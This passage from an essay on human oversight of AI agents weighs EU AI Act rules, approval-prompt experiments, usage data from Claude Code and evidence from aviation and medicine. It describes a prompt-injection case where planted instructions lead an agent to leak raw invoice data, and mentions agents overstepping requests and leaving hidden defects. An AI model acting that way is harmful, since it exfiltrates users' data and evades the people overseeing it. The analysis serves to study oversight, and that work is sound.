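Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22. As worded, Article 22 seems to require only that a human take part in the decision, so an employee who approves everything unread might satisfy it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which that employee wouldn't provide. A manager who doesn't approve individual rejections, but has the training, time and authority to stop the agent, might prevent more harm than the employee would.

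This comparison is somewhat unfair to Article 22, because it sets the wording of Article 22 against the purpose of Article 14. The 2018 guidelines already exclude token involvement, and SCHUFA shows that the court will look beyond the person who formally decides. Baum and Laux do cite SCHUFA, but only on what counts as a decision. They also acknowledge that it is hard to say how much risk oversight has to remove, since nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough". Article 14 could therefore be as easy to satisfy on paper as they fear Article 22 is.

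The two articles also protect against different things. An applicant who wants somebody to consider her own case gets more from Article 22, which gives her a right she can use today. Oversight under Article 14 can be effective even if some wrong rejections go unnoticed. But if the agent marks down everyone who took parental leave, a manager who watches results across all 300 applications is more likely to notice than one who approves them one at a time. Both laws will cover the hiring agent, so applicants will have both protections.

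Article 14(5) of the AI Act is also hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's broader claim that an overseer, as such, is not a necessary link in the decision. It makes confirmation by two people necessary, and it is part of an article headed "Human oversight". This doesn't refute their definition, because Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to explain the Act's own terms, but it does show that the Act uses "oversight" more broadly than they do.

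Ben Green's objection applies to both kinds of rule. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies then do harm, because they make it acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms, and they shift the blame from the officials and vendors who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who failed to correct it. He would move the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan.

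The best reply is that an oversight rule legitimises a bad system only if regulators accept bad oversight. Under the ICO's draft, a company's decisions remain solely automated if its reviewer is only a token one, so the company must still provide the safeguards. The rule also gives rejected applicants something to challenge, which they would lose if the rule were removed and the agency used the algorithm anyway.

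Green is right that a promise of human review needs evidence first if that promise is what persuades a legislature to accept a risk-scoring tool. The reply assumes that regulators check, but the ICO's evidence of inconsistent practice suggests that many token reviewers go undetected. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping the rules. For example, a company could put a few deliberately wrong rejections in the manager's queue and report how many the manager stopped.

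### Whether the idea is incoherent for general-purpose AI

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) call human-in-the-loop oversight "conceptually incoherent" for many police uses of general-purpose AI. These systems are built on large language models and can attempt almost any task someone describes.

Relins and Birks think oversight works for narrow AI. A facial-recognition tool has a known error rate and produces a match score. The officer adds context the tool lacks and decides what to do, without checking its calculations. A language model that summarises a case file, by contrast, takes over the officer's own analysis. To find an error in the summary, the officer must either know the correct analysis already, in which case the summary wasn't needed, or work it out, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save. They conclude that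 a police force can have the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

Checking an answer can take less work than producing it. Suppose an officer needs two hours to read a file and write a summary, but only 30 minutes to check each statement in a model's summary against the page it cites. If one summary in five is so bad that the officer has to start again, the average time is 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 54 minutes. The officer saves an average of 66 minutes per file while still checking every statement.

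Supervisors routinely check work without repeating it, but Relins and Birks argue that a language model's work is different. A colleague's reasoning is some guide to whether the conclusion is right, whereas a model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. That is a good reason not to rely on the model's explanation, but a reviewer can still check the answer against the original page.

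Their argument is much stronger for omissions. If the summary leaves out a witness who saw a second car, all its statements and citations can still be correct. The officer will find the omission only by reading the file, which takes most of the two hours. A 54-minute review therefore protects against false statements but does very little to catch omissions.

The argument is weakest against approval of a specific action. A clerk can compare the account number on the $4,800 invoice with last year's contract in a minute, without repeating anything the agent did. This is close to the division of labour that Relins and Birks accept for narrow AI, since the clerk contributes information from outside the system. This division no longer works if the clerk has to approve a settlement based on the agent's summary of a 60-page contract, because the reason for the settlement is complex even though the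 action is simple.

Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can solve the problem by reserving careful review for high-stakes uses. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. As with the SCHUFA score, an output's importance depends on how someone later uses it. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers develop ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks. Even a reader who rejects the word "incoherent" could accept a pause for case summaries, because a police force would first need to know how often its officers notice what is missing.

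## Experiments on people who approve actions

The earlier comparison of approval with a log assumed that the clerk refuses 60% of the wrong payments. Three experiments published between August and November 2026 measured what share of bad actions people refuse, and the results range from 14% to 76%. That range is too wide for a company to choose a catch rate from it without knowing why the results differ.

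### A dangerous command among routine ones

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's argument for making auto mode, which uses a classifier, the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

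The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

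If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than auto mode's alone. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so a person added as a second check will probably catch a smaller share of what the classifier lets through than of commands in general.

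Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear.

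Fatigue is also a small part of the problem here, because Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Their results give little reason to count on Turan's assumption that a reviewer who gets five actions a day, rather than 500, reads each one carefully. The catch rate of Turan's simulated reviewer never falls below 20%, whereas the testers started below that and got worse.

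The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. It is also unclear how well they could understand a command, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of its article and developers in a chart. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts, so the 13.6% could reflect some ability to spot danger or just occasional random refusals. The comparison also favors the classifier, because Anthropic built it to block clearly dangerous commands. In the company's March test on real cases of agents overstepping, the classifier missed 17%.

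Outside critics have mostly focused on other parts of the announcement. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads, agreed on his blog that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that auto mode still lets 11% through, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. *Auto mode di Claude Code*, an article on the Italian news site Punto Informatico, called the new default a dangerous choice that could lead to more prompt injection attacks. Neither disputed the figure for the human testers, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

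### Deciding in advance

If people answer individual prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when no agent is waiting for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated personal assistant through one day of tasks that included sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

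Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had already let eight actions through, and 44 people decided on the remaining ten, which included all seven that went beyond the request. In the third, 35 people first set standing rules. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

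People who approved every action let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the request. The rate depended heavily on the action:

| Action beyond the request | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by people with standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
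| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Many travellers would be glad to have someone confirm their flight, and excluding that call lowers the rate for people who saw every action to 32%. Yan's labels record whether the user had asked for an action, not whether the user would mind it.

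People who wrote standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who decided on every action themselves (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rule writers chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under a permissive rule.

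It isn't clear why they approved so much. The group blocked less in total, even counting actions stopped by a "never" rule. Those rules removed people's most cautious decisions from the prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the prompts that remained but can't explain the lower total. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but that is a guess that can't be tested with Yan's data.

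Some evidence suggests that people approved actions they didn't want. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar unrequested actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" and later received a prompt about the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, but a person who wants to keep an agent out of private messages would be safer with a rule that settles the question. Nobody had asked the assistant to read any of the private information it sought, yet only ten of the 35 people chose "never" for it.

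The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but once the time spent writing them is counted, they saved only about 13 seconds on average, which could easily be chance. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a company can't judge an arrangement by asking its users whether they feel in control.

Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial random assignment. This probably didn't create the result, because the gap was 25 points among the people recruited before then. The seven unrequested actions were scripted and took place in a single session of about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at risk. The four categories were also very broad. A rule such as "never send money to a new account" might have worked better than one that treated an airport ride and a lounge pass alike. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules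 based on a user's repeated decisions, and could use a short countdown as a veto window for reversible actions.

### What the prompt shows

Yan's participants could understand each action from its description. Often a description isn't enough, because what makes the action wrong happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice office. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the rows it came from and to the user's original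 instruction.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful proposals, for a total of 960. The first display briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third and fourth also included the user's instruction and everything the agent had done. The third listed the steps in time order, while the fourth connected the relevant steps in a sentence above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sentence didn't call the action a violation, so the volunteer still had to judge whether it was one.

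| Display | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

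Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the same facts by consequence led to ten fewer harmful approvals out of 120. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero. The evidence that the organised display saved time is a little stronger. The estimated saving was about five seconds per decision, with an interval that just excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each display.

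The organised display didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps: they approved seven out of 30 with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through several others, and that a small diagram of its history might work better.

The volunteers always saw a correct sentence. In practice a program has to write it, and in a separate test the researchers' program detected 107 of 120 violations. When the program misses a violation, a reviewer might read a reassuring sentence about a harmful action and trust it more than a prompt with no sentence. The aquarium study described earlier gives reason for this concern, since its better display left people more confident when they missed an error. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up study in which some of the sentences are deliberately wrong.

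### Consent and veto in cockpits and drone control

Aviation researchers found similar failures among people with much more training. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in which the automation needed their agreement before it acted. Every descent contained a conflict, either because an instruction from air traffic control had incompatible goals or because the automation carried out a reasonable instruction in the wrong way. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

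Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers an explanation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check only the instruments that would confirm what they expect to happen, so they don't notice extra actions by the automation. For example, when a pilot enters a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach. The pilot sees that the runway is correct and doesn't check the restrictions. A clerk could make the same mistake by checking a payment's amount and recipient without noticing that the agent also wants to replace the supplier's account number for all future payments.

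Olson also describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. A reviewer can miss an error in an approval prompt in the same way, even if the prompt contains everything they need.

None of this shows whether people pay more attention when their approval is required than when they can only veto. The drone experiments that compared the two had conflicting results. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that people supervising up to four simulated drones performed best and understood the situation best when the computer needed their consent. A follow-up study by Ruff's group in 2004 found no difference.

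Cummings and Mitchell ran their own test with 12 people, three for each of four designs. In busy sessions, people using the design closest to consent performed worst. This is weak evidence about consent, because the design also highlighted upcoming busy periods, and people reacted by asking for too many schedule changes. In the veto design, the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within about 30 seconds. Operators with this design destroyed more wrong targets than those using two of the other designs. Cummings and Mitchell suggested automation bias, the habit of not looking for evidence that a computer is wrong, as a possible cause. But operators with the most basic design also destroyed more wrong targets than those two groups. Like those groups, they fired the weapons themselves, so automated firing can't explain their errors, but they had a text table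 of the schedule instead of a graphical timeline. The whole experiment had only eight wrong strikes, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

The case for approval over a veto still depends on what happens when nobody responds, because these experiments don't show that approval makes people more attentive.

### Why the catch rates differ

The 2026 experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but some of the differences are easy to see.

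| Reviewers | Share of prompts that were bad | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan's participants who saw every action | 39% | 59.7% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues' participants, facts organised by consequence | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

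A simple decision rule shows how rarity, readability and stakes could work together. Let *p* be the share of actions that are bad, *h* the loss from approving a bad one and *k* the cost of refusing a good one. Suppose the reviewer notices something in the prompt that is *L* times as common among bad actions as among good ones. Refusing then costs less on average than approving if

*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*k* / *h*).

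Wrongly refusing a good $4,800 payment might cost $50 in phone calls and delay. If half of all payments are bad, the right-hand side is then about 0.01, so the clerk should refuse anything that isn't clearly fine. It rises to about 1 if one payment in 100 is bad, and to about 10 if one in 1,000 is. A warning sign that is five times as common among bad payments as among good ones would justify a refusal at one in 100 but not at one in 1,000. Even a perfectly rational clerk will therefore miss a larger share of bad payments when they are rare. A less readable prompt lowers *L*, because the clues the clerk notices are weaker, and lower stakes reduce *h*.

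People also seem to respond irrationally to rarity. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, which earlier research had found in visual search. When people look for something rare, such as an abnormal cell in a blood sample, they answer "no" more often and miss more of the real cases. The paper attributes the misses to a shared bias rather than random slips, so several people who see the same rare cases tend to miss the same ones. If that carries over to approval prompts, requiring a second clerk's signature would add less protection than the two clerks' individual catch rates suggest.

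Rarity may explain much of the gap between Anthropic's testers and the others, but this is still conjecture, and some of the evidence is against it. In Yan's experiment, 70% of the prompts were for bad actions among people who saw only the ten actions the model had picked out, compared with 39% among those who saw every action. The first group approved slightly more of the bad actions, 46.1% against 40.3%, a difference that could be chance. Olson and Sarter's pilots often missed conflicts even though every flight contained one. Rarity may matter mainly when bad actions are less than a few per cent of the total. A real invoice office would be in that range, and only Anthropic's experiment comes close to it.

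The evidence on readability is better, because Hossain and colleagues changed only the display and kept the scenarios the same. The catch rate rose from 45% to 76%. The difference in readability between a shell command and "Buy your $25 airport lounge pass" plausibly explains part of the gap between Anthropic's and Yan's results, though this is untested.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that had left hidden defects in their work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. To help reviewers find such defects, a prompt would have to be clearly worded and also tell them which check to run, since more effort on the wrong checks doesn't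 help.

Nobody in the three experiments stood to lose anything, so stakes alone can't explain why the results differ. A more promising explanation, though also conjecture, is that Yan's and Hossain's participants only had to decide, while the prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers during a coding session. If it is right, a clerk whose job is to review payments may do much better than 13.6%, but a salesperson who approves an agent's payments between phone calls may not.

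Hossain and colleagues call for experiments that vary how rare the violations are. To show people 120 harmful proposals at a rate of one in 100, researchers would need 12,000 decisions for each display, or about 110 hours of reviewing at 33 seconds per decision. This may be why so many laboratory studies use a far higher proportion of bad cases than people see at work.

A company can test its own reviewers more easily. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, which is essentially what Anthropic's vendor did. Ten planted payments would be enough for a rough answer. If catching at least four counts as a pass, a clerk who catches 60% of bad payments will pass about 95% of the time, and one who catches 14% will fail about 96% of the time. The software must block the planted payments even if the clerk approves them.

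Planted errors also make bad cases less rare, which might by itself keep the clerk more alert. The study of rare-event labelling tested a related idea by varying how often positive cases appeared among practice items with feedback, while keeping the real stream the same. The company loses some of the benefit of planting errors if the clerk starts treating every suspicious payment as a probable test. It should at least thank the clerk in the same way for catching a real error and a planted one.

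The answer could change which arrangement the company chooses. By the earlier rule, approval prevents more loss than a log if the approver's catch rate exceeds the log reader's detection rate multiplied by the share of the money the company can recover. Suppose the log reader finds 13 of every 24 errors, as in the aquarium researchers' third study. An approver who catches 13.6% of errors then prevents more loss than the log only if the company can recover less than a quarter of the money. An approver who catches 76% prevents more loss even if the company can recover all the money.

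### When the gate does the harm

The displays that helped people refuse harmful proposals also made them refuse more harmless ones. This trade-off looks good when the two kinds are equally common, but worse when harmful proposals are rare. At the same rates, if ten of 1,000 payments were bad, reviewers shown the short description would refuse 4.5 bad payments and about 83 good ones. Reviewers shown the display organised by consequence would refuse 7.6 bad payments and about 140 good ones, which is nearly 19 more good payments refused for each additional bad one stopped. In practice, reviewers would probably refuse fewer good payments, since people who rarely see a bad payment refuse less of everything, but they would also stop fewer bad ones.

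Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a delay, which for most invoices is a late fee. Automated gates involve the same trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues used their program to block actions directly, one agent finished 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104, while the number of harmful actions it carried out in another 120 runs fell from 52 to 6. But when the program received only part of the agent's records and blocked any action it couldn't assess, the completion rate for harmless tasks dropped to 77%.

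Delays can be dangerous in medicine. In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a trial on prescriptions that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Ordinary warnings had little effect because doctors saw so many of them. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the researchers built a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The software was checking a person's decision, rather than a person checking the software's, but the order still had to wait.

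The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new stop or to the hospitals' existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes of 57.2% of alerts with the new stop, compared with 13.5% under the existing procedure. Over the 194 alerts in the group with the stop, that is about 85 fewer repeat orders than the existing procedure would have produced. Some of those orders may have been appropriate, because some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs.

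The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the stop had waited too long for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. There was about one serious delay for every 21 repeat orders that the stop prevented, and the trial was too small to show how many bleeds the stop prevented. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave half the clinicians without it.

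Most computer warnings about prescriptions have had better results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported improved prescribing and most of those that followed patients reported improved outcomes. The review lists Strom's trial as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. Most of the alerts interrupted the doctor, but an alert that the doctor can dismiss immediately can't cause a three-day delay in treatment.

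After the trial, the two hospitals kept the procedure that had scored 13.5%. When a doctor orders both drugs, a pharmacist calls to discuss whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still receive the combination.

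## What usage data and fieldwork show about approval

The researchers knew which actions were bad in the experiments, but nobody labels actions in advance in everyday use. Usage records therefore show how often people approve actions, but rarely whether they should have.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. The company doesn't explain the rise. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which may well be true. An approval rate alone can't confirm this, but the company's experiment with 1,053 testers supports it.

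### What a 97% approval rate can show

Suppose 98 of every 100 prompts are for harmless actions. A perfect reviewer approves those 98 and refuses the other two. A very good reviewer, who refuses 90% of the bad actions and 1% of the harmless ones, approves about 97.2% of all prompts. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% of prompts at random approves 97%. The last two approval rates are almost the same, but the very good reviewer stops 90% of the bad actions and the random one stops 3%.

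A high approval rate proves poor review only when bad actions are common. If a reviewer approves a share *A* of all prompts, and a share *p* of the prompts are bad, the reviewer's catch rate can't be higher than

(1 − *A*) / *p*.

Users who approve 97% of prompts reject only 3%, so if 10% of the prompts were bad, they could be stopping at most 30% of the bad ones. If 3% or fewer were bad, they could in principle be stopping all of them.

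Nobody has published the share of Claude Code's prompts that a careful person would approve, though Anthropic says most are probably for safe, routine commands. Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, found that auto mode's classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. If each of those sessions had one block, and the average session had 20 actions that the classifier checked, it blocked one action in 200. A careful person with the same standards would then have approved 99.5% of the actions.

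Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic cites the gap between this and the 3% rejection rate for individual actions as evidence that people look harder at plans. They probably do, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, while few care how an agent lists the files in a folder. The 39% rate therefore isn't evidence that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

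Medicine has an older version of the same puzzle. In the warfarin trial described earlier, clinicians under the hospitals' existing procedure reordered the drug within ten minutes of 86.5% of alerts. A high override rate is the concern here, whereas a low one is the concern when people review an agent's actions, because approving an action means agreeing with the software. But some of those patients did need both drugs, and the rate doesn't show which clinicians had thought about the decision.

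### Telling review from rubber-stamping

To find out whether people are really reviewing, a company has to look at more than their answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several measures, including the planted errors described earlier:

| Measure | Sign of real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The reviewer refuses them | The reviewer may learn to recognise the tests |
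| Review time | It rises when an action is more complicated | The reviewer may leave the prompt open and do something else |
| Questions asked | They increase when more is at stake | The prompt may already contain everything the reviewer needs |
| Disagreement over time | It doesn't fall as the reviewer gets tired | The agent may have improved |

Planted errors are the most direct of these measures because the company already knows the right answer. The others are better for comparing a reviewer with their own past behaviour than for setting a pass mark. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for performance ratings, and that people may start changing their behaviour to score well. For example, a clerk who knows that the company wants 30 seconds spent on each payment can wait 30 seconds and then approve it without checking.

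A company can also have an expert check a random sample of the actions that people approved. In the example with two bad actions per 100, about one in 500 of the very good reviewer's approvals is bad, compared with ten in 500 for the person who refuses at random. The company could therefore usually tell the two apart by auditing 500 approvals from each, although their approval rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

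### Actions that never produce a prompt

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, as their total suggests, about 97% of those who wrote a standing permission gave one with practically no limit.

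At some point, 62% of users had switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and in those sessions no action waited for the user's approval unless the user switched the checks back on.

Many people seem to create standing permissions just to get rid of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a very small study, reports that 13 of its 16 participants used "Always Allow" for this reason, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The study also tested a possible remedy called ConLeash, a program that limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary such as one folder. Participants granted these narrower permissions about 3.5 times as often as they granted standing permissions with the ordinary design, so people who want fewer prompts may accept limits if the software offers them.

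Another way to reduce prompts is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can reach only certain files and services. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox contains the agent only if someone configures it correctly, but unlike a broad standing permission, it doesn't silently widen what the agent may do.

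### What experienced users do instead

People who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

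That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with experienced users intervening no more often per action. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may do more in each turn. If it does twice as much, an interruption rate of 9% per turn is slightly lower per action than the original 5%. The news site The Decoder summarised the finding as experienced users not intervening much more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

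People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't measure how many interruptions prevented harm.

The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It estimated that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way" and that 0.8% were irreversible. A model classified the actions using whatever context was available. The phrase "in some way" could cover both a clerk who must approve a payment and one who only gave the agent its instructions.

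Some engineers have dropped most approval prompts but still require approval for actions they consider risky, including some that affect other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes several, all at companies that Anthropic chose to feature in promoting the product. Kai Zhou at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual review before the agent's comments on a colleague's work go out. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks every call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

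### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how much harm occurs with manual approval and with auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

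Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested, and unlike the experiment with paid testers, this comparison comes from real work. But it doesn't show whether auto mode caused the difference, for three reasons.

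**The percentages are shares of flagged sessions.** Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because an attempt that the classifier blocked can still look alarming in the record. But auto mode sessions may also run longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm, which would make their lower rate more impressive.

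**Users chose their own mode.** If other engineers switch to manual approval for live systems, as Kunsman does, the manual sessions contain more of the work in which an agent can damage a live database. Careful reviewers would then have a worse record simply because their work was riskier.

A model did the grading behind the 2.4% figure. In March, Anthropic found that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually misclassified the action as authorised by the user. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the harm as something the user asked for and leave it out of the 2.4%.

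A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random, grade a random sample of all their sessions, and have people check some of the grades. The August change of default is a partial substitute. It applied to individual and team plans before enterprise plans, so Anthropic could compare how the rate of harm changed in each group.

### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of harm by collecting 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

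Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, including six of those 80, a prompt appeared but lacked information the user needed. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products and periods, but the count doesn't show that agents do more damage when nobody approves their actions. Public reports can't show how often approval works either, because people rarely post about a deletion they prevented by refusing approval.

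The sample also over-represents dramatic losses that people noticed. Where reports included these details, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately and 40% of the harm was permanent. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for all mistakes by coding agents.

Approving actions more carefully wouldn't have dealt with most of the causes. Zhong and colleagues found that model errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software to 218. Their remedy is a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The user sees which files changed instead of working out what a command will do. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a file such as a private key. In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less. In 11 tasks with hidden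 side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could still reject them.

### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four kinds of oversight in their interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025:

- *A priori control*: setting limits and standing instructions before the agent starts.
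- *Co-planning*: working out a plan with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring*: watching the agent and stepping in.
- *Post hoc review*: checking the result afterwards.

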